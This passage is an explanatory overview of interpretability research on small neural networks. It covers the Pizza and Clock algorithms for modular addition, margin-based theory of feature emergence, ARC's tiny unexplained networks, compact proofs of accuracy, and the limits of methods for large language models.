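The Pizza method has a weakness when the two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle. The average of 9 and 3 is the centre, which has no angle. The average of 10 and 4 is also the centre, so it can't distinguish the two sums, although 9 + 3 = 0 and 10 + 4 = 2. A network that uses the Pizza method should therefore assign lower confidence to its answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite, and a Clock network should not.

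The measurements matched this prediction. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in the network with fixed attention, the formula for the Pizza method explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of all sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Both original networks were fully accurate, so testing their answers alone would not have shown that they worked differently.

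Yip and colleagues worked out how the neurons double the angle. Each neuron has an input angle, and its value depends on how close the averaged point is to that angle. The neuron's contribution to the scores has an angle twice as large as its input angle. Adding up these contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is two thirds of cos(a + b − c), which is the score the method needs. More neurons make the rectangles thinner and the approximation better, while the rule for a typical neuron still fits on one line, so a wider layer is easier to describe here.

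These successes cover only some of the networks that learn the task. Of the one-layer transformers that learned to add perfectly in the main experiments by Zhong and colleagues, only 34.31% placed the numbers on circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later. A new network that learns the same task may therefore not use the Clock.

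Some networks may also seem unreadable because researchers analyze them in the wrong way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer that learned to multiply modulo 113. Earlier studies had found that such networks seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. But the usual frequencies are based on ordering the numbers so that each step adds 1, which suits addition. An order in which each step multiplies by a fixed number makes more sense for multiplication.

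For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 4 by 5, one can add their places in this list, fourth and fifth, to get 9. The list repeats every six places, so place 9 is the same as place 3, where the number is 6. This is correct, since 20 = 14 + 6. When the researchers put the numbers in this order, without changing the network, they found that its representation of the numbers used only a few frequencies and that its neurons fell into clear groups.

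### Deriving the features from the training goal

Modular addition is also one of the few tasks for which researchers can explain why training leads to particular features. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) starts from the tendency of training to produce large margins, which also helps to explain good predictions. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, on the sum where this difference is smallest. Larger weights can increase the margin without changing the network's method, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same overall size.

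They studied networks with a single hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. They proved that if such a network has at least 4 × (p − 1) neurons, where p is the modulus, every solution with the largest possible margin has two properties:

- each neuron uses exactly one frequency;
- every frequency has at least one neuron.

Other settings of the weights also get every sum right but lack this structure. Their margins are smaller, so training with a very weak penalty on large weights should avoid them. In experiments, the trained networks had the predicted structure and approached the largest possible margin.

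The theorem requires many neurons, at least 448 for p = 113. Adding neurons makes the network's structure more predictable, at least up to that number.

The theorem only partly matches the transformer. It assumes that the network trains on all possible sums, but the transformer was trained on only 30% of them. It also predicts that the network will use all 56 frequencies, whereas the transformer used five. Morwani and colleagues therefore explain why neurons specialize in single frequencies, but not why the transformer learned frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still lists as an open problem precisely how such features emerge. It offers a theory for a similar two-layer network, which learns the frequencies one after another, much as a deep linear network learns the components of its task.

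Zhang and colleagues hoped for this in 2016, when they expected that answering the training question would make networks more interpretable. But researchers first found the features by examining trained networks, and the theory that accounts for them came later.

### Tiny networks that are still unexplained

Even very small networks can be hard to explain, which suggests that the number of weights may not be the main obstacle. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks on short lists of numbers or similar inputs. ARC describes them as challenging test cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

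One of the tasks is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A person can describe a method in one sentence, but the trained network may use a different one. A program can generate as many training examples as needed for a task like this, so having more weights than training data is unlikely to be what makes the networks hard to explain.

Researchers can explain a network with 226,688 weights but not one with a few hundred, partly because they use different standards for an explanation. Nanda and colleagues wanted to identify the algorithm and show that the network depends on it. ARC also wants to account for the network's errors. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), a talk about ARC's small networks, proposes a practical test. The analyst has to calculate a network's average loss from its weights, without running it on sample inputs, and be at least as accurate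 as an estimate from samples that uses the same amount of computation.

Suppose the loss varies from input to input with a standard deviation of 1. Running the network on 10,000 random inputs then gives the average loss to within about 0.01. An explanation passes the test if it leads to a calculation that is at least as accurate and takes no longer than those 10,000 runs. The explanation "the network finds the second-largest number" fails because it gives no information about how often or how badly the network goes wrong. Nobody seems to have reported whether the trigonometric explanation of modular addition would pass.

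Another reason may be that a small network has to use the same few weights for several jobs. The modular-addition network had enough neurons to use dozens of them for each frequency, which made the pattern easy to see. With only a handful of neurons, there may be no repetition to notice. This explanation is plausible, but the published excerpts and summaries of ARC's work don't show whether it is right.

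### Turning an explanation into a proof

One way to measure how much of a network an explanation covers is to use the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. If the explanation doesn't cover some part of the network, they have to assume that this part lowers accuracy as much as it possibly could. A good explanation should therefore give a short proof and a high guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for judging how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

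One study used small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has 8,320 weights, calculated from the published dimensions, but two sentences explain how it works. The network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. It copies the numbers it attends to. If the largest number is 40 and the next largest is 38, the 40 gets about 12 times as much attention, so the network outputs 40.

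They trained 151 such networks with different random seeds and tried 102 types of proof on each. The table gives averages for three of these types.

| Type of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16,777,216 possible inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each one | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of a number | about 2 million | 70.2% |

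The proof in the first row requires no understanding, and its guarantee is exact. The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third uses more of the explanation but guarantees much less. Some proofs that simplified the network further guaranteed only about 30%.

The two-sentence explanation is correct, but the gap between 70.2% and 99.92% indicates that it leaves out things that matter for a guarantee. Part of the gap may come from the methods of proof. For example, Gross and colleagues could not find a shorter way to check the copying step, and they suspect this is because they do not understand how the network does it. Their proofs also did not lead to any new insight into the networks.

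The main difficulty was noise. Suppose an explanation describes 100 parts of a network almost perfectly, with an error of about 0.01 in each. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. Cancellation cannot be assumed in a proof, so the bound has to allow for a total of 100 × 0.01 = 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

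This is a real disadvantage of size. With 10,000 parts instead of 100, the likely total error grows tenfold and the worst case a hundredfold. An explanation could be good enough for most purposes but useless for a proof. They suggest that future work might aim for estimates that hold in typical cases rather than worst-case guarantees. Hilton proposes something similar.

Yip and colleagues checked their account of the Pizza networks with a similar method. They used only the weights to calculate how far the sum of the rectangles can differ from the exact area. This gave a meaningful limit on the error without running the layer on every pair of numbers. With p = 59, one could try all 3,481 pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of p.

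### Sparse networks and large language models

The modular-addition network is readable because only a few frequencies matter. Some researchers try to train networks to have similar simplicity. The survey by Barez and colleagues includes weight-sparse training, which makes most weights exactly zero, among the methods for making networks interpretable from the start. A neuron with 512 possible inputs but only five nonzero weights depends on just five values, and an analyst can examine each of them. But the network also has fewer ways to fit the data, so it may perform worse than a dense network of the same width.

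Nearly all language models in use are dense. To find circuits in them, researchers sometimes build a *replacement model*, a more readable model that uses features to approximate the original's internal values. For a given input, they can then draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. The graph explains the original model only to the extent that the replacement works the same way. Whatever the replacement doesn't reproduce remains unexplained, like the noise in the proofs.

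Barez and colleagues do not claim that such methods give a full explanation. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They also say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the dangerous failures that ordinary behavioural tests miss.

Nanda and colleagues were also cautious about larger models. Their analysis took a lot of manual work for a single circuit, and larger models have more circuits and bigger ones. Automation could reduce the work, but the researchers also had prior knowledge that more work cannot provide. Mathematicians already knew how to add angles, so the researchers could recognize the method when they saw sines and cosines in the weights. There is no such formula for identifying ships, so an analyst who found the CIFAR-10 classifier's method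 might not recognize it.

Modular addition is also a poor test of Lillicrap and Kording's argument. Its 12,769 answers all follow from one short rule, so the network had no incompressible facts to learn. The example shows that surplus weights need not prevent an explanation, but their argument about balloons concerns tasks that have no short rule. The CIFAR-10 classifier probably falls between these two cases. It doesn't need facts about who holds balloons, but it may have learned hundreds of separate visual clues for ships, each useful for only a few photographs. A full list could be too long to be of much use, while the few clues that mattered for the grey ship might fit on a page.
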